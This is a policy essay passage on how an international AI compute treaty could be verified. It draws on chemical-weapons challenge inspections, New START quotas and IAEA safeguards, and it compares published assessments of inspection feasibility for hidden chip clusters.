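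Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever made such a request. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

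Governments rarely explain why they didn't request a challenge inspection, but their incentives are fairly clear. An accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how it found out. If the host moves the evidence in the days before inspectors enter, a clean report makes a guilty state look innocent and embarrasses the accuser. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own. In Syria, governments could turn to special OPCW and UN missions, which investigated attacks without a challenge inspection. The first request becomes a graver accusation the longer nobody uses the procedure. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent.

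The right may still have deterred some violations, since a state that cheats can't be sure that nobody will use it, but it did not stop Syria from hiding munitions.

An AI treaty could make these visits routine by giving each side a yearly quota that it may use without accusing anyone. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year in this way, though only at declared sites. Suppose 200 undeclared buildings in a country each draw about 10 megawatts, one of them hides a cluster, and inspectors may visit ten a year. They have a 5 per cent chance of finding the cluster that year if they choose at random, but a 50 per cent chance if purchasing records or an informant narrow the list to 20 buildings. Most visits would find an ordinary site such as a paper mill, which would embarrass nobody because a visit under the quota implies no accusation.

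### Rights that would make access real

Inspectors have to choose the place and time of an inspection themselves, and how fast they must arrive depends on what they are looking for. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills about 1,250 servers weighing around 160 tonnes in total, so removing it would take many lorries and probably more than a day, but staff can erase the records and models in minutes. Inspectors should therefore be able to watch the exits, power supply and network links within hours, even if negotiations over entry take longer.

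The treaty can also make erased records matter less by treating an undeclared cluster above a certain size as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then need to establish only that the chips exist, not what they had computed. This would make challenge inspections much easier to accept at military sites, because the host could use managed access to hide everything else. However, armed forces would also have to declare their large clusters.

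Some sites need inspectors all the time. An inspector who visits an AI chip packaging plant twice a year could miss an entire shipment, and nobody could later reconstruct it with confidence. Resident inspectors and cameras, like those at the missile factory gates, would keep a continuous count of the chips. The largest data centres may also need constant inspection, at least until remote monitoring devices can be trusted.

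The treaty also has to specify what happens when the host refuses. *Beyond Access* (Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that the real test of nuclear safeguards comes when inspectors cannot reach a site or data stop arriving. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 and referred it to the Security Council 15 months later, in September 2026. Two months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

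A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could break the 10^26 cap in 29 days, so an AI treaty would need deadlines of hours and days. The host might have a day to admit inspectors or offer another way to resolve their concern. If it did neither, it would have to cut power to the site and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. If it refused this too, the other side could suspend its own obligations. These steps would not force a host to admit inspectors, but they would stop it from gaining months by negotiating.

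### Judging whether this is feasible

Several groups have judged the feasibility of AI verification as a whole, and their conclusions are closer than they sound. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and 26 colleagues, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Harack and colleagues expect this to be possible for data centres within a few years if states make a serious effort to build the equipment. They are much more pessimistic about mobile devices and weapons that use AI. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually become confident in verification, but stress that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker. Miles Brundage co-wrote both papers. The two groups differ mainly in how much they expect of untested equipment, and engineers could settle much of that disagreement by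 building the equipment and paying people to try to break it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart accept that many ideal tools are missing, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them if governments have enough political will. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. But this approach relies on governments' willingness to be inspected, which is lowest between rivals, and it works better at known sites than at unknown ones.

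*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues from nuclear history that technical limits have constrained verification, but that the main obstacles have been political. It also warns against worst-case thinking. No system can rule out every hidden cluster, so a government that demands certainty will never sign an agreement.

MIRI and these nuclear specialists agree that politics is decisive. They disagree mainly about how much harm a single missed violation would do. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so one hidden project could defeat the purpose of its treaty. That is why MIRI wants a very low cap and a search for clusters that satellites can't find. If a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would only give its owner a temporary lead that others could detect and answer, a treaty could tolerate some blind spots, as nuclear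 treaties have. Better sensors would shrink the blind spots but would not settle which view is right.
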